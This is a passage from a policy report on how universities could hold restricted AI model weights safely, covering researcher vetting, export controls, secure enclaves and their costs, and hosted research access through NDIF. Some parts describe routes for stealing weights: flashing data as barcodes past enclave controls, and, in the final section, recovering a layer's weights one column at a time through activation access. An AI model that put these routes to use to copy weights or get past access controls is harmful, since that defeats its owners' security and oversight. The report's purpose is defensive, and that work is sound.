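An insider programme is meant to reduce the chance that someone with legitimate access will steal, and to detect it quickly if they do. The organisation screens people before giving them access, logs what they do with it, trains colleagues to recognise warning signs, and gives those colleagues someone to tell in confidence. It also looks more closely at a person's activity after a dispute or resignation.

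Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent* (2026) proposes that AI companies vet employees more closely the more sensitive their access is. For most employees, the company would check only their immigration status and whether they appear on government lists of restricted people. Those who query unreleased models or run tests involving biological weapons or hacking would get a closer check that includes their travel, business and personal ties to certain countries. The few who could move raw weights or disable a model's safeguards would get the most thorough investigation, using criteria adapted from government security clearances, such as financial vulnerability.

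The idea makes sense for a company with thousands of employees. But in a university lab that has a copy of the weights and studies how safeguards fail, nearly every researcher on the project would meet both criteria for the top group. The lab would have to investigate all of them thoroughly, which is another reason to have three users instead of 14.

Documented cases of academics taking material are few, and the charges often shrink:

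- In 2013 US prosecutors charged a researcher at the Medical College of Wisconsin with economic espionage over a possible cancer drug. He had been about to leave for a post at a Chinese university. They soon dropped that charge, and he agreed to plead guilty to accessing a computer without authorisation, according to Cossins, in *Accused Scientist Reaches Plea Deal*.
- In December 2019 officers arrested a graduate student at a Boston hospital who was about to fly to Beijing with vials of cancer cells in his luggage. Prosecutors said two others from the same lab had already taken material to China, writes Grens, in *Grad Student Arrested Trying to Smuggle Specimens to China*. He later pleaded guilty to making false statements.
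- In July 2025 officers at a Houston airport stopped a breast cancer researcher who had worked at MD Anderson Cancer Center since 2022. He was no longer employed there as of 1 July, and they stopped him on the 9th. They said two phones and a laptop held evidence of the centre's files, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Former MD Anderson researcher charged* (2025). The Daily Texan's *Former MD Anderson researcher charged with stealing cancer research to China* (2025) lists the charges as theft of trade secrets and tampering with a government record. These are allegations.

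All three people had left or were about to travel, which supports paying most attention to the last weeks of a person's stay. But the cases are a skewed sample, because officers can find a vial in a suitcase or files on a phone but not a file uploaded the week before. All three also involve China, partly because American investigators have looked hardest at links to China. From 2018 to 2022 the Justice Department ran a programme aimed at Chinese espionage, and several of its cases against academics collapsed.

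Far more approved researchers have exposed UK Biobank data by accident than have been caught stealing it. Carelessness is probably also more common than theft in labs that hold model weights, though theft would probably do more harm.

### What a university may check

A university can fairly easily confirm a student's identity, enrolment, publications and references, and can compare names with government lists. Further checks involve privacy law and, for the many doctoral students who are also employees, employment law.

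California, where several large AI companies and some leading universities are based, has one of the stricter laws on background checks. An employer that pays an outside firm to investigate someone's background must disclose the nature and scope of the inquiry in writing, get written permission, and let the person request a copy of the report. Just Security cites testimony to the US Senate that these requirements can prevent companies from checking for foreign influence, because investigators don't want the candidate to read a counterintelligence assessment. A federal privacy law also limits what an American university can tell a developer about a student's record without the student's consent.

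Choosing people by nationality is riskier. *Tips to Avoid Discrimination When Hiring for Export Controls Jobs* (Mays, Berk and Whitten) warns that employers who screen applicants this way often quickly break anti-discrimination law. The law has a national security exception, which JD Supra describes as often overlooked. The exception is most likely to help when a law or government contract requires the restriction. A university that excluded foreign students only to comply with a developer's private licence would be in a much weaker position.

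A lab that excluded foreign nationals would lose many of its researchers. Of the people who earned American science and engineering doctorates in 2024 and reported their citizenship, 38 per cent (16,738) held temporary visas, according to the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics. FASEB (2025), a federation of American biology societies, reports that over half of science postdocs come from abroad. With so many foreign researchers, a few prosecutions are almost no evidence that any one student is a security risk.

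Governments can vet people in ways that universities can't. Britain requires students from many countries to get Foreign Office clearance before starting postgraduate work in certain sensitive subjects, so the university doesn't have to judge their connections. In the United States, a presidential memorandum of June 2026 told security agencies to help willing AI companies with vetting. The reasons for giving that help apply equally to a university that holds those companies' weights, and a developer could ask for its academic partners to be included.

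Most US research security measures since 2018 concern established academics. The National Academies' *National Science, Technology, and Security Roundtable Capstone* (2025) lists several, including compulsory disclosure of faculty members' funding and a ban on joining certain foreign recruitment programmes. These measures do little about master's students who stay for less than a year.

### When showing a file to a student counts as an export

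If someone in the United States gives a foreigner access to controlled technology or source code, the US Export Administration Regulations treat this as a "deemed export" to the country where the recipient most recently held citizenship or permanent residency, as Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains. US permanent residents don't count as foreigners for this purpose. A professor may therefore need a licence to open a controlled file for a visiting foreign student.

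Most campus research is exempt from these rules under the fundamental research exclusion. According to COGR's *Research Security Regulations* (2025), the exclusion covers the results of research that scientists ordinarily publish and share, as long as neither the sponsor nor the contract restricts publication or foreign participation. An agreement for dangerous weights could easily include both restrictions. A developer's right to hold back details from a paper, or a clause limiting the project to US citizens, might take the lab's results outside the exclusion. The weights themselves would probably be outside it anyway, since the lab received them rather than producing them through its research. Without the exclusion, whether anyone needs a licence depends on whether the government controls the technology.

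As of early December 2026, no entry on the US control list covers model weights as such. There was one for a while:

1. In January 2025 the outgoing Biden administration created a classification, 4E091, for the unpublished weights of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It required a licence for exports worldwide, with exceptions that included some deemed exports, according to Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*. Small biological models are far below that threshold, so it would not have covered most of the models that a university lab is likely to want.
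2. In May 2025 the Trump administration said it would not enforce the rule.
3. On 19 November 2026 the Commerce Department formally removed the classification, as Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports.

The Commerce Department has shown that it can restrict access to a model by letter, without a list. On 12 June 2026 it sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person anywhere could have access to its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models, including Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. The company couldn't separate users by nationality at short notice, so it turned both models off for everyone. A second letter on 26 June exempted its foreign employees and some trusted partners for Mythos 5, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). On 30 June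 the department withdrew the controls, "including deemed export", in the commerce secretary's words as quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026).

The legal basis was doubtful for people who only chat with a model over the internet. They never receive the weights, and the department has long held that using software remotely, without downloading it, isn't an export. Its November rule narrows that position for large data centres but doesn't abandon it, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Direct access to weights, however, is probably a release of technology, according to Harvard Law Review. A similar letter about a model held on campus would therefore have a stronger legal basis than the one Anthropic received.

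At the average rate for science and engineering, about three of the eight doctoral students in the illustrative lab would hold temporary visas. If such a letter arrived, those three would have to stop work on the model that day. The university could apply for licences, but each application covers one person, who must stay away from the controlled work while it is pending. A visitor on a one-year stay could spend much of it waiting. The investigator should therefore know in advance which users a nationality rule would affect, and make sure someone else can look after the machine.

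Export controls can apply to a model's outputs even when they don't apply to the model itself. Just Security warns that a test for biological or hacking abilities could produce controlled information and release it to whoever runs the test. If the information falls under the separate rules for military technology, the government's policy is to refuse licences for Chinese nationals. The article suggests keeping some people out of tests designed to produce weapons-related answers, and otherwise basing access on a person's contacts and conduct. That seems a better rule for a lab than a ban based on nationality, because it affects a few experiments and leaves most of the work open to everyone on the project.

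### Papers, theses and code

People in academic labs need to publish, especially those who will leave soonest. A doctoral student has to produce a thesis that examiners can read, and a postdoc has perhaps two years to write the papers they need to get their next job. Other researchers expect to see the code and, in machine learning, often the trained model.

The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, found that awareness of security was patchy across universities and that researchers, under pressure to publish, had little incentive to follow the government's guidance. ITPro's *UK AI research is under threat from hostile nations* reports that the institute recommended requiring universities to give new staff and postgraduate researchers accredited security training as a condition of their grants, and to assess the risks of AI research before publishing it.

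Security training would help prevent accidents, such as a student uploading a folder of code without noticing the adapter inside it. It would not remove the incentive to break the rules deliberately. If a student spends two years on a restricted model and the developer then objects to the central result, the student may lose half a thesis, while the professor has other papers. The student then has a strong reason to publish before asking permission, or to post the fine-tuned model so that reviewers will believe the result.

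The lab can reduce conflict over publication before the work starts. It can agree with the developer on which results the student may always publish, such as how often a safeguard fails, and which need review, such as the exact method for removing it. It can build the code on a harmless public model, so that others can run everything except the final experiment. A staff scientist, whose career depends less on the next paper, can take on the parts most likely to face objections. Some research would still be impossible to publish in full, and the lab should tell students this before they choose the project.

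### Labs that already restrict people

One reply to these concerns is that universities already know how to restrict access. Some work with anthrax or plague, others have defence contracts, and American research universities have been subject to the deemed-export rule for decades.

The rules for dangerous pathogens are the closest model. In the United States, anyone who will have access to a listed pathogen, including students, must first pass an FBI security risk assessment. Approval lasts at most three years, and the laboratory must notify the government immediately when it ends someone's access. Laboratories holding the most dangerous pathogens must also assess people's suitability before they start and keep assessing it afterwards. Universities do valuable research under these conditions, which is good evidence that academic work can continue when only a short list of approved people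 has access.

Vetting has limits even at military laboratories. The FBI concluded that the anthrax letters of 2001 came from Bruce Ivins, a scientist with authorised access at the US Army's biodefence laboratory. He kept working there for years afterwards and died before any trial.

Defence projects use technology control plans, which set out in writing who may see controlled technology and under what conditions. The government expects a plan to cover management commitment, physical and information security, screening, training and self-evaluation. A lab holding model weights could adopt such a plan almost unchanged. It should also log prompts and outputs, as Just Security recommends for AI companies.

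The reply is therefore largely right that a university can restrict people. It is less persuasive as a defence of giving weights to an ordinary lab, because restricted projects don't operate like ordinary labs. Pathogen labs are also covered by a law that provides for an FBI check, which no private developer can order, and criminal penalties for breaking the rules. Some universities, including Stanford, generally refuse research that they can't publish or that excludes people by citizenship, so an investigator there might need an exception before requesting the weights.

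## Whether a separate secured environment works in a university

Universities that accept restricted defence projects often run them in a secure enclave, which avoids some of the problems of a shared cluster. People outside those projects can't log in, and the computing centre can shut the enclave down for an urgent update without stopping hundreds of unrelated projects. Several American universities have passed outside assessments of their enclaves, but they built them for defence contracts and regulated data, not model weights.

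### How an enclave works

The university starts by drawing a boundary around everything that will store, process or send the protected files. Purdue University, in Indiana, first did this about ten years ago. According to EDUCAUSE Review's *Leveraging Cloud Services for NIST SP 800-171*, Purdue's ordinary network was meant to make sharing easy, and some of its administrators were foreign nationals, whom certain defence contracts exclude. Purdue didn't want to displace those colleagues, so it left the campus network as it was and built a separate environment.

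The boundary of a secured environment tends to grow to include supporting systems. At the University of Colorado Boulder, even help-desk tickets were a problem, because a user reporting a fault may describe how the system works, and the rules protect that information too. Schnell (2022) reports in *Secure Research Initiative* that the team was considering a second ticketing system just for the enclave.

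To log in, a researcher needs an approved account and usually multifactor authentication. Some universities also restrict which computer the researcher can use. Virginia Tech's restricted cluster, according to the university's *CUI* guide, accepts logins only from secured computers on campus networks. It also does not accept SSH keys, which intruders exploited in the 2020 attacks on European clusters.

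Most people work in the enclave through a virtual desktop. The programs run on a machine inside the enclave, while the researcher's own computer receives a picture of the screen and sends back keystrokes and mouse movements. The university can block USB drives and disable copy and paste between the two machines. These controls protect weights better than documents. Anyone can photograph a secret page with a phone, but a one-gigabyte model written out as text would fill about 400,000 screens of 5,000 characters each. A program that flashed the data as barcodes for a phone to film would be much faster, so the enclave still has to control which programs run.

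Files enter and leave through a checkpoint that Purdue's staff compared to an airlock. Incoming files wait on a separate server while a program scans them for malware. In Purdue's original design, one project member put outgoing files in a holding area, and a second had to read and approve them before they could leave.

The enclave also logs what people do, and its administrators shouldn't be able to alter the logs. Purdue planned to give administrators no rights over the audit system. The University of Florida's enclave, HiPerGator-RV, also encrypts every file so that only the owner and people the owner has chosen can open it. The *HiPerGator-RV Security Overview* says that administrators can't decrypt anything that nobody has shared with them. If a file's only owner leaves, the contents are essentially lost, which is useful for leftover weights but would be a serious problem for most data.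 Florida keeps copies of most users' keys in case a court orders access, so the protection depends on how well it guards those copies.

### A researcher's day inside

Suppose a postdoc is studying why a biological model's safeguards fail, and is working in an enclave like Weber, the campus cluster Purdue opened for restricted work in 2019. *Cloud to Ground Secured Computing* (Ellis, Route and colleagues, 2021) describes how people used Weber at the time.

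The postdoc has already gone through several steps to get an account. At the University of California, Riverside, for example, staff read the project's contract and help write a security plan. The principal investigator signs an agreement on charges, and everyone on the project attends a live training session, according to UC Riverside's *UCR Secure Research Enclave* (2026).

The postdoc uses a password and a code to connect to the enclave from a university-managed laptop, then opens a virtual desktop that looks much like the one on Purdue's ordinary clusters. The laptop can't reach the rest of the internet while it is connected to the enclave, so the postdoc reads papers on a second computer.

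The day's experiment needs a list of test inputs that a colleague prepared outside the enclave. The postdoc uploads the list to an inbox folder, then adds a specially named file to show that the upload is complete. Every five minutes a program looks for new files, scans them for malware and moves the clean ones into the enclave. The experiment also needs a software package that the enclave doesn't have. On an ordinary cluster the postdoc would download it in a minute. In Purdue's first enclave, staff had to vet, document and install every package, so under that rule the postdoc would send a request and work on something else.

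In the afternoon the postdoc submits the job and goes home. The virtual desktop keeps running after the laptop is off, and the results are there the next morning. To show the group a chart, the postdoc copies it to an outbox folder, marks it as ready and collects it outside the secured environment a few minutes later.

An enclave like this could lose a model at that last step. By 2021 Purdue had dropped its two-person rule for exports and let one authorised user send files out alone, because people revising a report up to a sponsor's deadline often couldn't find a colleague to approve the transfer. Ellis and colleagues say this did not compromise security, since Purdue logged users' actions and gave them more training. That may be true for reports, which the sponsor is waiting to receive. But a malware scan doesn't detect weights, and a log only helps the university find out after a model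 has gone. An owner of weights should insist on a second approver, and the lab should arrange for one to be on call before deadlines.

### Purdue's ten years

Purdue built its first enclave, REED, in 2015 and 2016 on AWS GovCloud, the part of Amazon's cloud meant for government work. It chose the cloud because it was short of space on campus and needed something quickly. The main complaint was the price. When professors bought a share of a campus cluster, they were used to paying only for the machines, while the university covered staff, networking and the building. In REED they paid an annual fee plus usage charges. One group's large computations cost nearly $4,500 a month, and no request for GPUs went further than a cost estimate.

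Weber halved the cost to professors. Purdue put it, with its own firewalls and storage, in a data centre inside a shipping container. Only US citizens, permanent residents and others whom export law treats as "US persons" may enter. Projects shared the storage and were separated by file permissions, so a kernel flaw could have exposed one project's files to another's users. That risk is smaller than on the main cluster, because everyone on Weber has been through an approval process.

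Purdue University's *Controlled Unclassified Information in Research (S-32)* (2025) also establishes who is in charge. It requires the research security office to review every request for access and the chief information security officer to attest to compliance. If responsibilities overlap or conflict, the vice president for IT decides. Many universities have no one with that authority, and a developer could reasonably ask who has it before sending weights.

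In July 2026 an independent assessor found that Purdue University met all 110 requirements for CMMC Level 2, according to the university's *Purdue obtains federal cybersecurity certification*. The certified system, PHASR, combines the university's secure high-performance computing, including Weber, with a Microsoft cloud for government contractors, where staff can quickly set up virtual machines. More than 150 researchers and support staff use it. The requirements also cover laboratory equipment, and the Aerospace Sciences Lab was the first lab to have its own certified systems. The Defense Department suspended its requirement for outside certification in July 2026 as well.

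Certification therefore came about ten years after the first enclave, though CMMC didn't exist for much of that time. Purdue doesn't appear to have published the total cost. Some of the money came from a $600,000 National Science Foundation grant, which supported the wider system for sensitive data and, according to Purdue, paid for workshops where universities compared their methods.

### Other universities, faster and slower

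Michigan State University began planning its enclave in autumn 2021 and built it in the cloud with an outside company. It held a mock assessment in January 2026 and passed the real one in April, with no deficiencies in either, according to its *MSU achieves key research security milestone* (2026). NC State also built its enclave in the cloud, in 2018, and was one of the first universities to pass its assessment, in spring 2025. Its director of research compliance said that the environment had been compliant earlier, but that a "lack of clarity around roles and responsibilities" had caused confusion, as NC State reports.

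Georgia Tech, which settled with the government over a score for an environment that allegedly didn't exist, launched a new enclave called Shield in 2025. Georgia Tech says an outside assessor has since confirmed that Shield meets all 110 requirements. This suggests that a university with a poor history can build a compliant enclave fairly quickly once it decides to. The certificate doesn't cover the machines in other Georgia Tech labs.

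Boulder had a harder time. Its enclave, the Preserve, runs in Microsoft's government cloud, which in 2022 lacked many features of the ordinary version, so staff had to write and maintain their own replacements. Hiring was difficult, and some of the outside vendors' work had to be redone. The university first gave researchers only the browser versions of office programs, which didn't work, so it added virtual desktops. People used to Macs and Linux had to learn Windows. Many programming tools were designed to connect to GitHub, which the enclave blocked, and importing large files was clumsy.

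The Preserve remained in use despite these problems. The University of Colorado Boulder now requires every project that needs CMMC Level 2 to use it, according to the university's *CMMC Requirements*. In November 2025, though, the university was offering only self-assessment at that level.

Some universities have no compliant computers on campus. Washington State University's *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC)* says that the university's general IT systems don't meet the requirements and that researchers must use its Amazon cloud, where the university promised a Level 2 service by November 2026. Washburn writes that the University of Nebraska had been preparing since January 2024 and still wasn't certified in September 2026. A developer planning a two-year project should therefore choose a university whose enclave already works.

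### What it costs

In July 2025, CASC collected the available figures on compliance with NIST SP 800-171. Two come from a COGR survey that counted universities with less than $100 million in research spending as small. The other two are federal estimates for one three-year assessment cycle.

| Cost | Smaller institution | Larger institution |
|---|---|---|
| IT spending (COGR survey) | $12,500 | About $147,000 |
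| Preparation and training (COGR survey) | $7,400 | $65,555 |
| Self-assessment (federal estimate) | $37,196 | $48,827 |
| Outside assessment (federal estimate) | $104,670 | $117,768 |

By these estimates, an outside assessment costs a large university about $69,000 more than a self-assessment, or $23,000 a year, which is a small amount to require of a university that wants to hold dangerous model weights.

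The table leaves out most of the expense of a new enclave. A fully isolated system also needs hardware, networking, storage, identity management, perhaps cloud services, and staff. CASC says the sustained costs "could be in the millions annually". Boulder's staffing makes this plausible. In 2022 its enclave had five dedicated staff and help from three other specialists. At an assumed $150,000 each in annual salary and benefits, the five dedicated staff alone would cost $750,000 a year.

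CASC also cites studies that put cloud computing at three to eight times the cost of running comparable machines on site. The cloud is quicker to set up than a campus enclave, which takes at least a year, and it can be cheaper for occasional work. If the multiples assume a machine in constant use, and the cloud charges only for hours used, renting is cheaper when the machine would be busy less than a third of the time at the low multiple, or less than an eighth at the high one.

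A weights project would add to these costs. The estimate below is for a university that already has a certified enclave and adds one machine with eight Nvidia H200 GPUs. The University of Illinois' *Invest in Compute Hardware* gives a price of $272,775 for the machine in April 2025. That price is plausible, since Arizona State University's *Rates and Services Pricing Card* gives $154,200 for a machine with four older H100s in September 2025, but prices may have changed since. Everything else in the table is an assumption.

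| Item | Assumption | Cost a year |
|---|---|---|
| Machine | Lasts five years | $55,000 |
| Electricity and cooling | 14 kilowatts all year, at 10 cents a kilowatt-hour | $12,000 |
| Locked cabinet, alarm and separate storage | $50,000, spread over five years | $10,000 |
| Half an administrator's time | $150,000 for a full post | $75,000 |
| Outside team that tries to steal the weights | One test a year | $60,000 |
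| **Total** | | **$212,000** |

The administrator and the break-in test account for nearly two-thirds of this. If the university had no further use for the equipment after a two-year project, the two years would cost about $617,000 in total. A university without an enclave would also need something like Boulder's five staff and an outside assessment, which would raise the annual cost to more than $900,000. Few research groups could pay that from a grant, but it is small compared with what a developer spends on a frontier model, and the developer could offer to cover it.

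### Enough GPUs for current models

An enclave designed for engineering reports may have too little computing power for AI research. Purdue University's *Weber User Guide* lists 15 ordinary CPU nodes and only two GPU nodes, each with a single V100, a chip from 2017. The guide gives 2024 as their retirement date, so Purdue may have replaced them. Purdue's open cluster, Gautschi, has 160 H100s, according to MeriTalk SLG's *Purdue University Powers Next Generation Research with Advanced GPU Clusters*. A Purdue group that trains models of one to ten billion weights said the H100 was one of the few chips that made this possible.

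Memory is usually the first limit. Running an 80-gigabyte model with 40 billion weights takes that much GPU memory, plus some working space. Training all of its weights further with the usual method takes about 640 gigabytes, or 16 bytes per weight, because the program also has to store a correction for each weight and a running record of past corrections.

| System | GPU memory available to one project | Run the 40-billion model | Retrain all of its weights |
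|---|---|---|---|
| Purdue's Weber, as listed | At most 32 GB on each of two machines | Only a compressed copy | No |
| University of Michigan's enclave | 96 GB, on two A40s | Barely | No |
| Virginia Tech's restricted cluster | 640 GB on each of two machines | Yes | Only by using both machines |
| One machine with eight H200s | About 1,130 GB | Yes | Yes |

The University of Michigan owns ten A40 GPUs but limits each principal investigator to two, and it doesn't support the fast links that let GPUs work closely together, according to its *Secure Enclave Services (SES) GPU Offering*. That is enough for statistics on patient records but too little for much current AI research. A small biological model would run on any of these systems, and a lab can often fine-tune a larger model with an adapter, which needs far less memory than retraining every weight.

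Florida has the most powerful equipment of these universities. Its supercomputer, HiPerGator, has 506 Nvidia B200 chips with 180 gigabytes of memory each, according to the University of Florida's *Facilities* (2026). The university's *UF leads the way in protecting research data* (2025) reports that an outside assessor has audited HiPerGator every two years since 2023 against HITRUST, a private security standard, and that it has met Revision 3 of NIST SP 800-171 since May 2025. But HiPerGator has over 7,000 users, so it still has the weaknesses of a shared cluster for holding a secret model. Florida keeps export-controlled projects in the separate HiPerGator-RV.

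### Slow systems and temporary money

Researchers have good reasons to avoid an inconvenient enclave. In REED, about 24 per cent of email threads with support staff concerned password resets, because people forgot to change their passwords every 60 days and got locked out. Weber removed that problem by using normal university logins, but users still complained that its Windows desktops were slow. None of the universities reports that anyone moved protected files elsewhere to save time, though they would have little reason to publicise it. The student who borrowed a colleague's UK Biobank login shows that people can easily get round rules when someone with access is willing to help.

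Ignorance may be as common a cause as impatience. In *Managing Controlled Unclassified Information in Research Institutions*, Yang, Smith and colleagues (2022) surveyed 189 students, researchers and IT staff, and 60.9 per cent said they knew nothing about CUI. Most understood the basics of the student privacy law, on which universities usually require training. Yang and colleagues conclude that people can learn the rules if they are taught. A lab with three approved users could train them in an afternoon.

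Researchers have less reason to move model weights out of the enclave if it already has the popular software for studying a model's internals, along with approved local copies of the packages that software depends on. Staff have to keep those copies up to date, which adds to their work.

Paying those staff is the harder problem over time. CASC warns against building an enclave with a one-time grant and no plan for after the grant ends. Boulder started with temporary project money, and in 2022 it was still working out how to recover its costs. Annual software licences were hard to charge for, because a research group may have months between projects. When the money runs out, the machine probably keeps running while updates arrive late and nobody closes old accounts, so the enclave can become insecure without any visible change.

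Enclaves can last when the university pays the people who run them. Florida has run HiPerGator-RV since December 2017 and covers the salaries of its research computing staff. UC Riverside pays for setup, security management and basic infrastructure, and charges projects for the computing they use, plus $135 at the start and $407 a year. The University of Alabama's *Secure Research* lists a higher charge of $2,086.11 per user per year. Now that the outside certification requirement is suspended, some administrators may question the cost. An agreement for weights should require the university to show a budget for the whole project, and to lock or delete the weights if the administrator's post becomes vacant.

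### Renting space in another university's enclave

Major research universities can lack an enclave too. The University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, for example, says it had reached only CMMC Level 1 and needed a dedicated enclave and secure laboratories for Level 2. A university without an enclave may be able to rent space in one instead of building its own. CASC says some institutions already subscribe to another's enclave, and the San Diego Supercomputer Center offers one as a service.

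Florida has gone furthest towards making this routine. Faculty at every university in the state can use HiPerGator on the same terms and at the same price as the University of Florida's own faculty. At the yearly rates in the university's *Price List*, eight GPUs in HiPerGator-RV with 64 processor cores and ten terabytes of storage would cost about $12,100. Certain outside organisations pay a full rate, which would be about $27,000. These prices are probably not for the newest chips, since the full rate for one GPU is $1,574 a year and an H200 at the Illinois price costs about $6,800 a year over its life.

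Renting also reduces the number of copies. If ten universities shared one enclave instead of each holding the weights, a developer would have only one site to inspect and one administrator's post to worry about. Using the invented 2 per cent annual risk for each copy, the chance of a leak in a year would fall from about 18 per cent to 2 per cent. The real reduction would be smaller, because a shared enclave has more insiders than a single lab and is more attractive to thieves.

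The main difficulty is deciding who is responsible for users from other universities. Boulder's staff found that compliance covers business processes and accountability as well as machines, which made serving several universities "challenging – but not impossible". The host university can close a visiting student's account, but it can't discipline the student and may not learn that the student has graduated. The home university knows when the student leaves but doesn't control the machine. Both would have to sign the agreement. The home university would promise to report departures the same day, and the host would set accounts to expire unless renewed.

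## Whether research needs a copy of the weights at all

Sharing one enclave among several universities reduces the number of copies of the weights, and with hosted access no university receives a copy. Whether hosted access is enough depends on what researchers want to do with the model.

The most systematic evidence is a few years old. *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models* (Bucknall and Trager, 2023) classified 66 AI safety papers, the latest from April 2023, by how the researchers accessed the models they studied.

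| Research area | Their own organisation's model | Public weights | API only | A mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment: making models behave as users want | 11 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Evaluation: measuring abilities and safety | 5 | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| Interpretability: explaining how models work inside | 14 | 9 | 0 | 2 |
| Robustness: withstanding attacks and unusual inputs | 2 | 3 | 1 | 1 |

None of the 44 alignment and interpretability papers relied on an API alone, but that doesn't prove such work needs a copy of the weights. Bucknall and Trager started with papers from five AI organisations, whose staff could often use their own models, and the APIs of the time gave outsiders little beyond prompts and replies. Still, seven academics among the 12 people Bucknall and Trager interviewed said that access to a suitable model often decided whether they pursued a project.

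### What each kind of research needs

Many researchers only need to query a model. A biologist predicting a protein's shape gets the same answer from a hosted model as from a local copy, as does a tester checking which requests a chatbot refuses. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats query access as the minimum for an informative audit. It argues that the results faithfully reflect how the system behaves in practice, and that querying carries less risk than deeper access.

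Researchers without a copy of the weights mainly lose precision. Suppose a model gives a particular dangerous answer once in 10,000 tries. Someone who asks 1,000 times has only about a 10 per cent chance of seeing it. If the host reports the probability of each output token, the researcher can calculate the chance of that answer directly. Some APIs report these probabilities, but their calculations are neither transparent nor exactly repeatable, according to *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026). Refusals can also hide what a model can do. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) therefore includes versions without trained refusals or filters among the things a developer can offer testers. A host can provide token probabilities and these versions without releasing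 the weights.

Fine-tuning can also run on the host's machines. The researcher uploads training examples, the host trains a new version, and the researcher sends it prompts. Nearly three-quarters of the alignment papers in Bucknall and Trager's sample fine-tuned a model. Their interviewees complained that companies didn't explain what their fine-tuning services were doing, which makes results hard to interpret. Some experiments also need a custom loss function (the score that training is meant to reduce) or need to leave part of the model unchanged. A good research service would allow both, but a biology lab would still have to send the host any unpublished measurements it wanted to train on.

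Interpretability researchers work with a model's activations, the numbers it computes at each layer as it processes an input. They might switch off a few neurons and see how the output changes, or train a probe, a small classifier that tries to read a fact from the activations. Researchers can usually do this without a copy of the weights if they can run computations on them, although *Beyond Release* (2025) gives interpretability as an example of research that often requires the weights. Bucknall and Trager point out that someone can switch off part of a model without knowing its original values, and can train a probe without seeing the activations it learns from.

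*How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* concludes that open weights are enough for many interpretability studies but not all, because questions about how training shaped a model often require training data or checkpoints as well. The developer has these, so if it hosted the model and was willing to share them, it could offer researchers more than a download of the weights would.

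Testing whether safeguards survive modification is the hardest of these to do when someone else controls access to the model. Özcan and colleagues describe early methods for making a model's safeguards harder to remove, including machine unlearning, which tries to erase dangerous knowledge from a trained model. To test whether the knowledge comes back, researchers have to attack the model as a thief would, by retraining it on harmful data, compressing it or editing its weights. An ordinary fine-tuning service may reject the harmful data, so the host would have to make an exception.

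A test on a hosted model can show that a safeguard fails, but it can't establish that the safeguard works, because the host may not have allowed the attack that would have broken it. Thorough tests are also slow. Testing every combination of ten datasets, five training settings and four methods means 200 runs, which would take one machine nearly 17 days at an assumed two hours each. Charnock and colleagues report that outside evaluators of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 had about a week before release, while the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI suggests at least 20 working days.

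Research on attacks is the best case for holding a copy of the weights, but fewer of these projects need one than it might seem. A lab can develop its attacks on a public model and use the restricted model only for the final tests. For those tests, the lab must be able to run its own code alongside the weights, which a host can allow in an isolated environment.

### An experiment on somebody else's machine

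The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), led by Northeastern University, already lets researchers study a model's internals remotely. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) gave it a $9 million award, according to NCSA's *DeltaAI Utilized in Groundbreaking Research Project to Democratize AI*. Researchers use it through a free program called NNsight. Fiotto-Kaufman, Loftus and colleagues (2024), in *NNsight and NDIF*, illustrate it with an experiment on Llama 3.1 8B, a small Meta language model:

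1. The researcher's computer downloads an outline of the model, which gives the names and shapes of its layers but contains no weights.
2. The researcher writes a few lines of ordinary Python. They give the model the prompt "The truth is the", set three neurons in one layer to the value 10, and mark the final output as something to save.
3. NNsight doesn't run these lines. It turns them into an intervention graph, a list of operations and the points in the model where each belongs, and sends that to NDIF as a text file.
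4. NDIF passes the file to machines that already have the model in memory. They run the model, pause at the chosen layer to change the three neurons, and carry on.
5. Only the values the researcher marked come back. In this case the change inverts the model's meaning, so that it produces "lie" where it would have said "truth".

The graph can also contain training loops and temporary changes to weights. NNsight works with any PyTorch network, and PyTorch is the most common software for AI research, so it should work with many biological models too. In the developers' tests, remote runs were faster than local ones for models with three billion or more weights, because users didn't have to wait for the model to load.

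NDIF's service is free in 2026 to researchers and educators with a US affiliation or an American collaborator, according to NDIF's *The Fabric*. NDIF's *Unlock the mysteries inside large-scale AI* lists Llama 3.1 405B among the service's models. At two bytes per weight, that model needs 810 gigabytes of memory, more than eight H100s have, so few university groups could run it themselves at that precision.

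Researchers often face obstacles other than access to weights. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues examined 184 interpretability papers and found that about 61 per cent of those since February 2023 used weak models, even though much stronger ones were available to download. They suggest that hardware and engineering were part of the reason. A lab that received restricted weights would face the same problem.

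NDIF offers only models whose weights are already public. Its developers say companies could use the same design for secret models, but it would need stronger defences. Anthropic built an internal system called Garçon that lets its researchers run any code on a remotely hosted model. That freedom makes it unsafe for several people to share one running copy, so each user needs their own, which is expensive. NDIF restricts users to a large set of standard operations, so it can serve many of them at once.

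### What the results can give away

NDIF gives users a copy of the weights so that their experiments can't alter the shared model. For a restricted model, the host would also have to stop users from saving that copy, and blocking the save command wouldn't be enough.

A researcher with unlimited power to read and change a model's activations could slowly copy its weights. Much of a model consists of layers that multiply a list of numbers by a table of weights. If the researcher sets a layer's input activations to a 1 followed by zeros, the output is the first column of the table, plus a constant in some layers that is easy to subtract. Moving the 1 along one place gives the next column, so 8,192 inputs are enough to recover all the weights of a layer that takes 8,192 numbers.

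A thief using this method still has to extract roughly as many numbers as the model contains, unless the thief compresses them first. *Creating a Resilient AI Ecosystem with NDIF and NNsight* (Bau, 2024) proposes limiting outgoing data, as RAND does. Bau, who works on NDIF, estimates that stealing a very large model could take the combined bandwidth of all the service's users for many months or years.

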